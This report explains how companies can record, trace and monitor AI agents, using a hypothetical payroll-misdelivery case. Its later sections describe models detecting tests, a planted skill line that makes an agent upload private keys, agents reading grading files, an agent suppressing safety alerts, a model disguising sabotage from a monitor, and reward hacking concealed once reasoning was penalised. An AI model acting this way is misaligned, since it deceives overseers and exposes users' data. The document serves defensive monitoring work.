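Missing baselines were also a problem in a November 2026 survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, run by Abnormal AI, a vendor of behavioural security products. According to its press release, 46% of security professionals were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reported that 43.6% had difficulty doing so. About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves only about one in seven in between.

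The split may have arisen because respondents had different agents in mind. A simple profile can describe the routine of an agent that fetches the same report every night, but not the behaviour of one that deals with whatever arrives in a mailbox. Another answer in the survey fits this explanation. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, the accounts that software uses, than from people. That category includes scheduled backups, which are highly predictable. Only about half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

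These are people's ratings of their own organisations, and the vendor benefits if companies conclude they need help, but its explanation is plausible. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents and that current detection tools focus mostly on human behaviour. The inventory is the easier problem, because a company can list its agents and name an owner for each, as the hospital in the NIST example lists its devices.

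However, a complete inventory would not have caught the payroll mistake, and a baseline might have made it harder to catch. If the accountant had not yet written to the new auditors, a rule against unfamiliar recipients would have flagged the correct address and let the wrong one through. To judge an agent's action, analysts need to know the task, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the request.

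### Why tests before release cannot replace monitoring

If an agent is hard to judge at work, thorough testing beforehand may not settle the matter, because models often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

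In a study that OpenAI described in December 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Researchers have mostly worried about the opposite, that a model would behave better in a test than in real use. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

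The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This makes sense, because a warning planted in a file looks much like a prompt injection to a model that is expecting one.

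A company could run into the same problem when it tests the office agent in a mock mailbox. Suppose a payroll file there has a header that forbids sending it outside the company. If the model treats the header as a planted instruction that it should ignore, the agent sends the file and fails the test, although it might have obeyed the header in real work. A different wrong guess could let an unsafe agent pass.

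Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. Still, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A buyer could therefore use such a test to choose between two agents, but not to predict how often the chosen one will ignore a warning.

More realistic tests reduce the gap. Williams and colleagues took real conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method usually predicted the direction correctly, but its estimates of the rates were less reliable. For one behaviour, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched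 the web, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect better engineering to reduce.

Better engineering would not solve the problem of rare failures. For example, suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, but a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce about one every day.

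Monitoring can complement tests, as it did with the model that uploaded its results to GitHub. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not covered that kind of behaviour. Staff discovered it because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring. The company then paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored access with stronger safeguards.

Monitoring also has gaps, which OpenAI describes in its December post. Users and tasks change, so successive models are hard to compare. A rare failure may take a long time to appear, and a monitor may miss it. When a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. Tests also find some failures before anyone is harmed, whereas monitoring would at best have told the accountant that the payroll summary had already gone.

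### Treating the agent as an insider

Some vendors think security teams already have most of what they need to monitor AI agents. An ITWeb article argues that access rights, activity monitoring and anomaly detection "extend naturally to agent behaviour", because agents work for people, through people's accounts. Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, applies its existing methods directly to agents, according to MSSP Alert. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, 78% already included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk (Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026)).

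In some respects, an AI agent resembles an employee more than a mail server. People do not give the same answer every time, their habits change without a recorded change in code, and a phishing email gives them a command hidden in data. They also misuse legitimate access, and monitoring tools such as Google's Facade already had trouble telling whether a permitted action was also a proper one.

Controls that limit what an insider can do work regardless of why the insider acts. If the accountant's agent could send documents only to a list of current suppliers and advisers, and somebody had updated that list in January, the payroll summary would not have reached the old firm. Requiring a second person to approve payments stops a confused agent as well as a dishonest clerk. Many companies have yet to apply these basic controls. In a survey commissioned by the agent-security vendor Zenity, 53%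 of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions (Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026)). Baselines of normal behaviour also work for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs, and probably work better for them than for people, because holidays don't interrupt an agent's routine.

The comparison is weaker where a control depends on motive. Insider programmes look for resentment, debt or a resignation letter, and the threat of dismissal deters some people. None of this helps with an agent that misread a request. The ITWeb article acknowledges that system logs do not show intent, so an executive whose agent sends hundreds of messages a day can look exactly like a criminal using the executive's password. Unlike an employee, an agent leaves a transcript that contains the request and often some written reasoning.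 This helps only if the company keeps the transcript and a person or program reads it.

Agents also fail together in a way that employees rarely do, because a company's office agents may all run on the same model. If the supplier replaces that model overnight, all of them can change, and comparing them with each other will not reveal the change. One message to a company-wide mailing list could also steer hundreds of agents at once, and a filter like Facade's, which ignores events that several similar users share, would discard the evidence. A company that uses its insider programme's peer comparison on agents therefore also needs to compare them with their own earlier behaviour, and to repeat its tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

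## What has to be recorded about an AI system, and how is an action traced to its source?

If an AI agent sends a payroll summary to a company's former auditors instead of its new ones, someone has to find out why. The agent may have used an out-of-date address, misunderstood the request or followed an instruction hidden in a message. Each cause needs a different fix, but the mail server's log is consistent with all three.

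### The records an investigator needs

To tell these causes apart, the investigator has to reconstruct what the agent read, what it did and which checks it passed.

| Record | Question it answers | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, both the user's and the standing ones | What was the agent supposed to do? | Send the payroll summary to the auditors |
| Material retrieved, with its source and age | What information did it act on? | An address-book entry last edited two years ago |
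| Model and version | Has the model changed since the task last went well? | The same model as in February |
| Settings, such as the temperature | How much did chance affect the result? | The supplier's default |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent do, and what happened? | It emailed the file to the old firm |
| Policy decisions | Which checks ran, and what did they allow? | The recipient passed because the accountant had written to the firm before |
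| Cost and time | Did the agent do far more work than the task needed? | Three model calls in about ten seconds |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The record needs two entries for the model, the name the program requested and the model that produced the response, because a supplier may point a general name at successive versions. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives telemetry from different programs a common format, has a field for each. If the requested name stays the same but the model that produced the response changes, that change is a possible cause of drift.

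The age of the material an agent reads is easy to overlook. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an out-of-date memory record at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. An investigator who reads only the last few steps will blame the wrong step.

### One task as a chain of linked records

Most tools store these records as a trace of the task, made up of timed steps known as spans. As *A²E* (2026) explains, each span has a start time, an end time and a status. Related spans share a trace identifier, and each one also points to its parent, the span that led to it. The payroll task might produce these eight spans, all with the same trace identifier:

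| Span | Parent | Step | Content | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent run | Request: send the payroll summary to the auditors | 10.4 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | Asks for the auditors' address | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call, address book | Returns the old firm's address | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | Asks for the payroll summary | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 | Tool call, file store | Returns the file | 0.2 |
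| 6 | 1 | Model call | Writes the message and asks to send it | 4.8 |
| 7 | 1 | Tool call, mail | Sends the message to the old firm | 0.9 |
| 8 | 7 | Policy check | Allows the recipient | 0.1 |

The investigator can read the trace backwards. Span 7 contains the wrong address, and span 3 shows that it came from the address book. The agent had read only the address-book entry and the payroll file before it sent the message, and neither contained an instruction. Prompt injection is therefore unlikely, and the company needs to correct its address book and its rule for outside recipients.

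The same trace identifier can link records from different systems. When the agent's software calls the mail server, it can send the identifier along with its own span number. If the mail server logs both, an analyst who starts from the sent message can find the accountant's original request. The link breaks at any system that does not pass the identifier on.

Real traces are often longer. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans, and a representative run of a database assistant produced 64. At 64 spans per task, a company whose agents handle 500 tasks a day would collect 32,000 spans daily.

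### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

Analysts cannot search traces from different suppliers' software together if one program writes "model" where another writes "engine". OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names for model calls, tool calls, retrieved documents, token counts (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write) and an agent's identity and version. They also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools.

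The OpenTelemetry project has not finished its conventions for generative AI. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. In November, *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) still gave their status as "Development", which means that names can change. Some names have already changed. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

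OpenTelemetry asks suppliers not to switch existing software to the new names by default, so a company may receive records with both old and new names. A detection rule that searches for the old name will find nothing in records that use the new one and will raise no alert. Security staff therefore need to note which version each program uses and test their rules after every upgrade.

According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), OpenAI's agent kit records model calls, tool calls, handoffs between agents and guardrail checks unless the developer turns this off. The OpenTelemetry conventions leave out the text of instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results unless somebody opts in. With the OpenTelemetry defaults, the payroll trace would show that the agent searched an address book, opened a file and sent a message, but it would contain neither the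 address nor the accountant's request.

### Whose action was it?

The trace connects the message to a request. The investigator also has to know which agent acted and on whose authority, but in Leeds the agent signed in as the accountant. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that agents should have their own identities instead of impersonating users, and that every action should pass a check of both the agent's identity and the authority a person has delegated to it. The mail server could then log that office agent 12 had acted for the accountant. Separate identities would also correct her baseline, because the files the agent opens would no longer count as hers.

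Companies already give software its own accounts, known as service accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against using them for agents, because developers tend to create long-lived credentials, leave them in configuration files and never review the permissions. An agent makes this worse, since it chooses its actions as it runs and can delegate work to other agents. The alternative has two parts:

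- An identity that other software can verify cryptographically and that lasts only minutes.
- A token, a small signed record of what the agent may do, which names the person it acts for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time.

A token that listed the new auditors as the only destination would have stopped the payroll message, but only if someone had entered the right firm. If software had filled in the destination from the same address book, the token would have allowed the mistake.

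Permissions that expire limit the damage from a stolen token, but a misbehaving agent may need to be stopped sooner. The scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) allows permissions to be revoked before they expire. It also separates delegation, a temporary right to act, from ownership, which ties the agent to the person responsible for it. An investigator may need to identify both the person who made a request and the agent's owner, since an accountant might make a request to an agent that an IT manager owns.

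Another safeguard is to keep credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request and carries out the operation. The agent cannot leak credentials it does not have, and the intermediary can keep a log that the agent does not write.

### When an agent starts other agents

Suppose the accountant's agent starts a second agent to format the summary, and that agent starts a third to convert the file. The third agent should need access only to that file, not to mail. Existing token-exchange standards can record the whole chain, from the accountant to the last agent, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain does not reduce the permissions passed along it. Unless another mechanism removes permissions at each step, the third agent may receive permission to send mail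 as well as access to the file.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one agent with an unverifiable identity undermines verification of every agent after it in the chain. An agent can also start a helper outside the approved interface. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), such a helper has no delegated credential, so the limit on permissions does not apply to it. A service that participates in the scheme would refuse the helper, but one that accepts an ordinary password would let it in.

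NIST has not settled these questions. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They proposed linking every agent to specific users and every action to the agent's identity, mostly with existing standards. They also asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and is still taking more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST also used the comments for a post on weak identity practices, which notes that many of the problems in identity management are decades old.

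### Agents that nobody listed

Tracing an action to an agent doesn't help much if the company doesn't know what that agent is. An inventory should list each agent's identity, owner, model, tools and permissions, and where its traces go. Most of the gaps in an inventory are AI tools that staff use without approval, often called shadow AI.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used a literature review and 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. Two of the signs they list could also help a company find unapproved AI tools. One is network traffic to the suppliers that run the models, which they rated highly valuable but only moderately feasible to collect. The other is public code, where employees may publish access keys or work written with an AI tool.

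A company can collect the first sign more easily than an outsider, because it controls its own network. If 40 computers contact a model supplier and the inventory accounts for 25 of them, staff have 15 to look into. This method misses models that run on a laptop, which send no such traffic, and AI use on employees' private phones. It also misses AI features inside ordinary office products, which send their data to the product's maker. Expense claims and the list of outside apps that employees have connected to their mail can reveal some of these uses.

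### What the agent reports and what the computer records

The records described so far come mainly from the agent's own software, and they can leave out most of what happened. If an agent runs a script, its transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the machines it contacted. The operating system can record those, because a program has to send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

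*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded the system calls and network traffic of every program the agents started. In one task, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a list of references. Its transcript showed one piece of code that looked up seven titles in a public database, while the system record showed 35 connections to that database.

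They also describe how an attacker could exploit the gap. The attacker adds one line to an agent's skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular task, telling the agent to refresh a cache before reporting. The script the agent runs to do this uploads the user's private keys to an outside server, then runs the check the user expects. The transcript contains one successful tool call, but the system record shows a program opening a private key and then connecting to a server outside the permitted list.

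Bühler and colleagues wrote fixed rules to test detection, such as rules against reading credentials or contacting hosts that a task does not need. They took one case from each of five kinds of attack and ran it five times with the malicious instruction and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules caught 14 of these, a recall of 78%. In all four misses, the script had added a hostile address to the settings of a code project inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. The harm would have come only when somebody later sent code to that address.

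None of the 32 runs without an attack raised an alert. With so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 9%, which would produce too many alerts for a company with thousands of runs a day to handle. Ordinary office work would probably break such rules more often than these tasks did, because its permitted hosts change from task to task.

The system record was also useful when there was no attacker. Bühler and colleagues gave three models 77 tasks, three times each, and examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 16 of them (18%), the agent had done something unrelated to the task, most often contacting an outside service. In six, it had read the files used for grading. Checking only the test results would have missed this behavior.

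The operating system does not record why an agent acted, so when an agent's purpose was unclear, the reviewers had to read its transcript. In the payroll case, the system record would show only a file and a connection to the usual mail server, while the request and the wrong address would appear only in the transcript. Comparing the two records also catches errors. A network connection that no tool call explains suggests a hidden action, and a reported test run for which no test program started suggests a false report. The comparison works best if software makes it for every task.

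System-level recording seems to add little running time. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, though run times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have been detectable. A bigger obstacle is that the customer usually cannot record an agent's system calls if a supplier hosts it. The customer may still be able to send the agent's model traffic through a gateway, a program that passes on requests and logs them. Wang notes that a gateway misses local tools and any call that bypasses it.

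### Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed

Comparing two records is useful only if nobody has edited them. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, asks whether reviewers can trust an agent's logs when an attacker may have tampered with them to hide an attack, and notes that an insider could disable logging to prepare a later attack. Agents can also interfere with monitoring, as when the OpenAI agent had safety alerts suppressed.

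A hash chain reveals changes to a log. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one letter of the text changes. Each log record includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody replaces the recipient's address in record 7, the fingerprint of that record no longer matches the copy in record 8. An intruder could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company also regularly sends the newest one to a separate system. If it does this hourly, an intruder who controls the log can rewrite at most the last hour of records without being noticed.

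The chain shows that a record has not changed since a program wrote it, but not that the record was true or that the program wrote down everything. Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". A second record can be used to verify an agent's actions, but a chain can preserve only what the agent wrote about its own intent. Missing records need another safeguard, such as a message every minute even when nothing happens, so that a gap shows that the logger has stopped. The agent should not have permission to change the logger's settings.

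### Separate logs hide a shared pattern

The same gaps are larger when several agents share a task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents for IT operations, each of which writes its own log. To follow one request, staff have to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing the trace identifier from agent to agent would let them match the log entries directly.

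A limit on each agent can fail if the records don't link each agent's actions to the original request. Suppose a company raises an alert when one agent sends more than 50 outside emails an hour. A coordinating agent starts ten helpers, and each sends 30 in an hour. No helper exceeds the limit, but the original request has produced 300 emails. A rule that counts emails per original request would catch this.

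People who approve an agent's actions can lose sight of the full sequence in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval request labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that conceals five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. This is a scenario, not a reported incident, because the paper's list of threats was compiled with the help of generative AI and expert review. When one agent's work sets off another's, no single screen shows the whole sequence.

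In a case that OpenAI disclosed and Bühler and colleagues summarise, several agents building a spreadsheet together had been told to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. Separate logs would show one agent uploading a file and another downloading one. Trace identifiers might not have helped, because a public file host does not pass them on. An analyst would have to match the two events by the file's name, address or fingerprint.

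### What it costs to keep the text

Most of these investigations depend on the text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons are that the text is often large, is expensive to store, and may be sensitive or subject to regulation.

Traces are large partly because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a task takes 20 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token. The new text comes to 160 kilobytes, but a trace that stores the full input of every call holds about 1.7 megabytes. At 500 tasks a day, that is a manageable 840 megabytes. A service with a million tasks a day would collect 1.7 terabytes, and storing each message only once would cut this to about a tenth.

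Keeping the text of only a sample of tasks reduces the volume but also the coverage. If the company's agents send two or three documents a day to the wrong recipient, as in the earlier example, and the company keeps the text of 5% of tasks, it will hold the text of one such mistake about every eight days. Software that chooses which text to keep after a task ends can keep the text of every task that sent a file out of the company, which isn't possible if it chooses at the start, before any email has been sent.

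Sensitive content in a trace is harder to deal with than the trace's size. In the payroll trace, span 5 would copy every employee's pay into a log store that the whole security team may be able to search. For busy live systems or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access rules, and keeping only a reference to it in the trace. The hash chain can then hold a fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself, so the company can delete the text without breaking the chain if an employee exercises a legal right to have personal data deleted.

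Some customers avoid the problem by turning off text logging. Wang describes an option in TrueFoundry's gateway that removes prompts and replies from exported traces but keeps the model names, times and token counts. Some model suppliers also agree not to keep business customers' prompts. If neither side keeps the text, nobody can find out why the agent in Leeds chose the old firm. Where the law lets a company turn off text logging, the company can still record who turned it off and when, so that an investigator can tell a deliberate gap from a fault or an attack.

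## How can an AI system's behaviour be judged while it runs?

A company's agents can generate tens of thousands of spans a day, far more than a security team can read, so software has to do most of the judging. It can check a tool call before it runs, which keeps the agent waiting but allows the call to be blocked, or afterwards, when it causes no delay but can only raise an alert.

### Rules checked against the action record

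A fixed rule checks the structured part of the record (the tool, its arguments and the earlier calls) and returns yes or no. One example is the supplier list that could have stopped the payroll message in Leeds.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, combine such rules into an "operational envelope", which consists of the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and the agent's degree of independence. A run complies only if every step satisfies the first four. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or pass a case to a person, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never reveal to customers that it has reported them. Software can check the ban on loans exactly, because approving a loan is a separate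 tool call. The ban on revealing a report is much harder to check, because the agent could reveal it in any number of wordings.

Rules are more reliable when software outside the agent enforces them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a software layer that handles every interaction covered by a policy, so that enforcement does not depend on the agent following the rules. Luong Tuan and Sanyal cite a Microsoft toolkit that enforces its rules in less than a millisecond, a negligible delay in a task that takes ten seconds.

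A rule can catch an action only if its author foresaw that kind of action and the log contains the details needed to recognise it. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested rules for picking out risky actions. The rules missed a software component upgrade and a call made through Python code because neither matched a keyword. They also missed two browser clicks because the log recorded each clicked element's number instead of its text.

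Some monitoring tools check an agent's actions against its own plan instead of a policy. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a platform that compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called, and lists the unplanned and missing ones. This could expose an agent that starts sending mail in the middle of a search task. It would not have helped in Leeds, where the agent looked up an address, opened a file and sent a message, all of which it would have planned to do.

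### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier reads text, such as an incoming email or an outgoing reply, and returns the probability that it contains, for example, planted instructions or personal data. Operators choose the threshold above which the software blocks the text or raises an alert. Because a classifier learns from labelled examples, it can recognise wording that no one has written a rule for. It is usually much smaller than the agent's own model and runs once per text, so it costs far less to run than the agent.

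A classifier for personal data would have found pay details in the message to the old auditors, but it would also have found them in a message to the new ones. To stop the mistake with this classifier, the company would have to hold every payroll message for a person to check.

Judging one text at a time also works poorly for some conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation can. OpenAI therefore adds a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. Attackers can also disguise the text, as in the tests where injections formatted as log entries passed four filters.

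A classifier can also judge a whole task from measurements of it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that applies boosted trees to 16 features of a trace and catches up to 98% of silent failures, which produce no error message. The detector learned from labelled examples, so it may do worse on new kinds of failure, as did the log detectors that Xiao, Sung and colleagues tested.

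### Testing for drift

A drift test compares one period with an earlier one to find out whether the agent's mix of work has changed. A common choice is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a scoring model. It needs only the share of events in each category:

PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

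Suppose 80% of an agent's tool calls in March read something, 15% write something and 5% send something. In April, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%.

| Type of call | Expected (March) | Actual (April) | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 80% | 60% | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Write | 15% | 25% | +0.10 | +0.511 | 0.051 |
| Send | 5% | 15% | +0.10 | +1.099 | 0.110 |

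The index is about 0.22. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher means a major change. April is therefore worth investigating, starting with the sent messages, which account for half of the index because their share tripled.

The index does not show whether the change is harmful. A tax deadline, a new user, a replaced model or a planted instruction could all produce the same 0.22. So could a return to normal, because swapping the two months does not change the result. The index also ignores changes inside a category. If the agent still sends messages 5% of the time but they all go to a thief, the index is zero.

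Rare categories add little to the index. If the share of calls that contact an unknown address triples from 2% to 6%, the index is only 0.05, even though these are the most suspicious calls. Teams therefore need a separate count, with its own threshold, for rare and risky actions.

The usual thresholds also don't account for the number of calls. With 1,000 calls, chance alone produces an index of about 0.002 on average, so 0.22 is a real change. With 50 calls a day, an agent whose behaviour has not changed will exceed 0.1 on about one day in seven. On more than half of those days, it will have sent nothing. The formula then fails because zero has no logarithm, so teams usually substitute a small share for zero.

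The result also depends on which earlier period the team uses for comparison. If the change from March to April had instead happened in ten equal weekly steps, and the team compared each week with the one before, the index would stay below 0.01. Comparing each week with a fixed reference period would reveal the change, as the slower of two moving averages did with the patient thief.

### Baselines for agents

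A behavioural baseline can include the order of an agent's calls as well as the share of each kind of call. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reduces each call to one of four letters. X means the agent looks at something new, P that it plans, and V that it checks its work, for example by reading a file it has just written or running a test. E covers everything else, such as changing a file or running a command. Each task becomes a short string of letters, which software can compare with the strings of earlier tasks, much as DeepLog compares sequences of log entries.

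Such a profile could show that an agent has stopped checking its work after each change, which the shares of reading, writing and sending might not. A fixed program can assign X, V and E with very little computation. Planning doesn't reliably show in the tool calls, so its letter depends on the agent's own report. Without the planning label, the payroll task is XXE whichever firm receives the message.

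Some agent failures follow a recognisable pattern. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a detector that finds agents stuck in a loop by looking for repeating patterns of calls with similar content. Other failures can look like successful runs. In *Agent System Operations* (2026), Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a software project that an agent builds without any error message but that still contains bugs, and a fault investigation that ends too early although nothing abnormal happened while it ran. They consider conventional log-based detection inadequate for such cases.

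Published results for baselines usually depend on a lot of preparation. TraceAegis, a system cited in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compares each new trace with templates of normal ones. Its reported F1 score is above 0.94, but it needs labelled templates for every scenario. Preparing them is feasible for an agent that processes invoices but nearly impossible for one that answers whatever arrives in a mailbox.

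Vendors such as Exabeam include baselines of normal agent activity in their behavioural analytics products, but they generally don't publish recall or false positive rates, so buyers can't compare products on either. In a trial, a buyer can measure recall by planting mistakes in a copy of the agent's environment, and the false positive rate by counting alerts during a month of ordinary work.

### Monitor models that read transcripts

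A monitor model can read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the actions fit the request. It reasons about the text, so it can catch harmful actions that no rule describes. But it costs much more to run than the other methods, because a capable model has to reread the growing transcript at each action.

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep most of the benefit at a lower cost by sending only selected actions to the monitor. Their system works in four steps:

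1. The agents' software writes every event to a separate store, where the agents cannot read or change it.
2. Before an action runs, fixed rules examine it. Some rules look at the action alone, and others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data reaching the agent followed by a message to the outside.
3. If a rule fires, the monitor model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives the task, the recent records and a description of the rule. It returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, with a reason.
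4. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the agent. The system then blocks the pending action and stops the agent.

Zhang and colleagues did not write the rules by hand. They began with a single rule that selected every action that could change something or send information out. A language model then revised the rules and the monitor's instructions in five rounds, after studying which runs the system had judged wrongly. They kept a revision only if it raised this score:

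J = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens per run / tokens per run at the start)

On the 80 runs used for tuning, recall rose from 47.5% to 95.0%. The final test used 149 other runs, 81 of them harmful, from tasks that were new to the system. These runs were recordings of older models doing simulated office work, sometimes under pressure from simulated colleagues to do something unsafe.

| Which actions the monitor model checks | Recall | False positive rate | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
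|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Those the original rule selects | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Those the tuned rules select | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Selective checking used 69% fewer tokens than checking everything, but caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. At 500 tasks a day, it would use about 7 million tokens instead of 24 million. The monitor caught ten harmful runs only when it checked everything. In five of them, the rules for choosing what to check had skipped the decisive action. In the other five, the selective monitor checked the action but rated it too mild to flag the run.

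In 14 of the 59 detections behind the recall figure, the monitor gave no verdict because its supplier's safety system had refused to process the transcript. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Without those refusals, recall would be at least 55.6%; the exact figure is unknown because checking stopped at each refusal. One refusal depended on the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Counting refusals as alarms is a sensible precaution, but it means recall can change whenever the supplier adjusts its safety system.

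The false positive rate is uncertain too. The 5.9% figure comes from four false alarms in 68 harmless runs, and the rate was 24.2% on a smaller validation set. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, a company running 500 tasks a day would get about 29 false alarms a day at the 5.9% rate, and one true alarm every three days. Stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated attacks on groups of cooperating agents, one to obtain a secret key and one to destroy a data store. The system caught all 20 attack runs, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless ones and used over 80% fewer tokens than full checking. But the harmless runs were easy because they contained almost nothing the rules would select. For future work, they list attackers who know about the monitor and harmless runs that include legitimate sensitive operations.

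The monitor would probably have missed the payroll mistake. A rule about sensitive data leaving the company would have selected the message for review, but the monitor would then have read a request to write to the auditors and an address-book entry for them. It would need the current supplier list to notice the error. The test also left out runs on which two graders disagreed, so it contained few borderline cases like this.

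A capable agent may also mislead its monitor. In one OpenAI test, researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to commit sabotage during an ordinary coding task. The model presented the forbidden change as a permitted, narrow test, and a monitor that could read everything except the secret instruction did not flag it.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can catch the cheating even when the actions look harmless. Reading the reasoning takes little extra compute for a monitor that already reads the transcript, and it can provide evidence of intent, which ordinary logs lack.

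The best-known early result comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025). Researchers gave a model coding tasks in which it had to make a set of tests pass. It sometimes cheated, for instance by making the software skip the tests, and often stated its plan in its reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack". Another model, GPT-4o, read the transcripts and caught far more cheating when it saw both the reasoning and the actions than when it saw the actions alone. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues emphasise in the underlying paper that GPT-4o was weaker than the model it monitored.

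OpenAI's researchers then tried to stop the cheating by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model no longer wrote down its intent. In this experiment the monitor read only the reasoning, so checking the model's actions might still have caught some of it. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to a model's reasoning.

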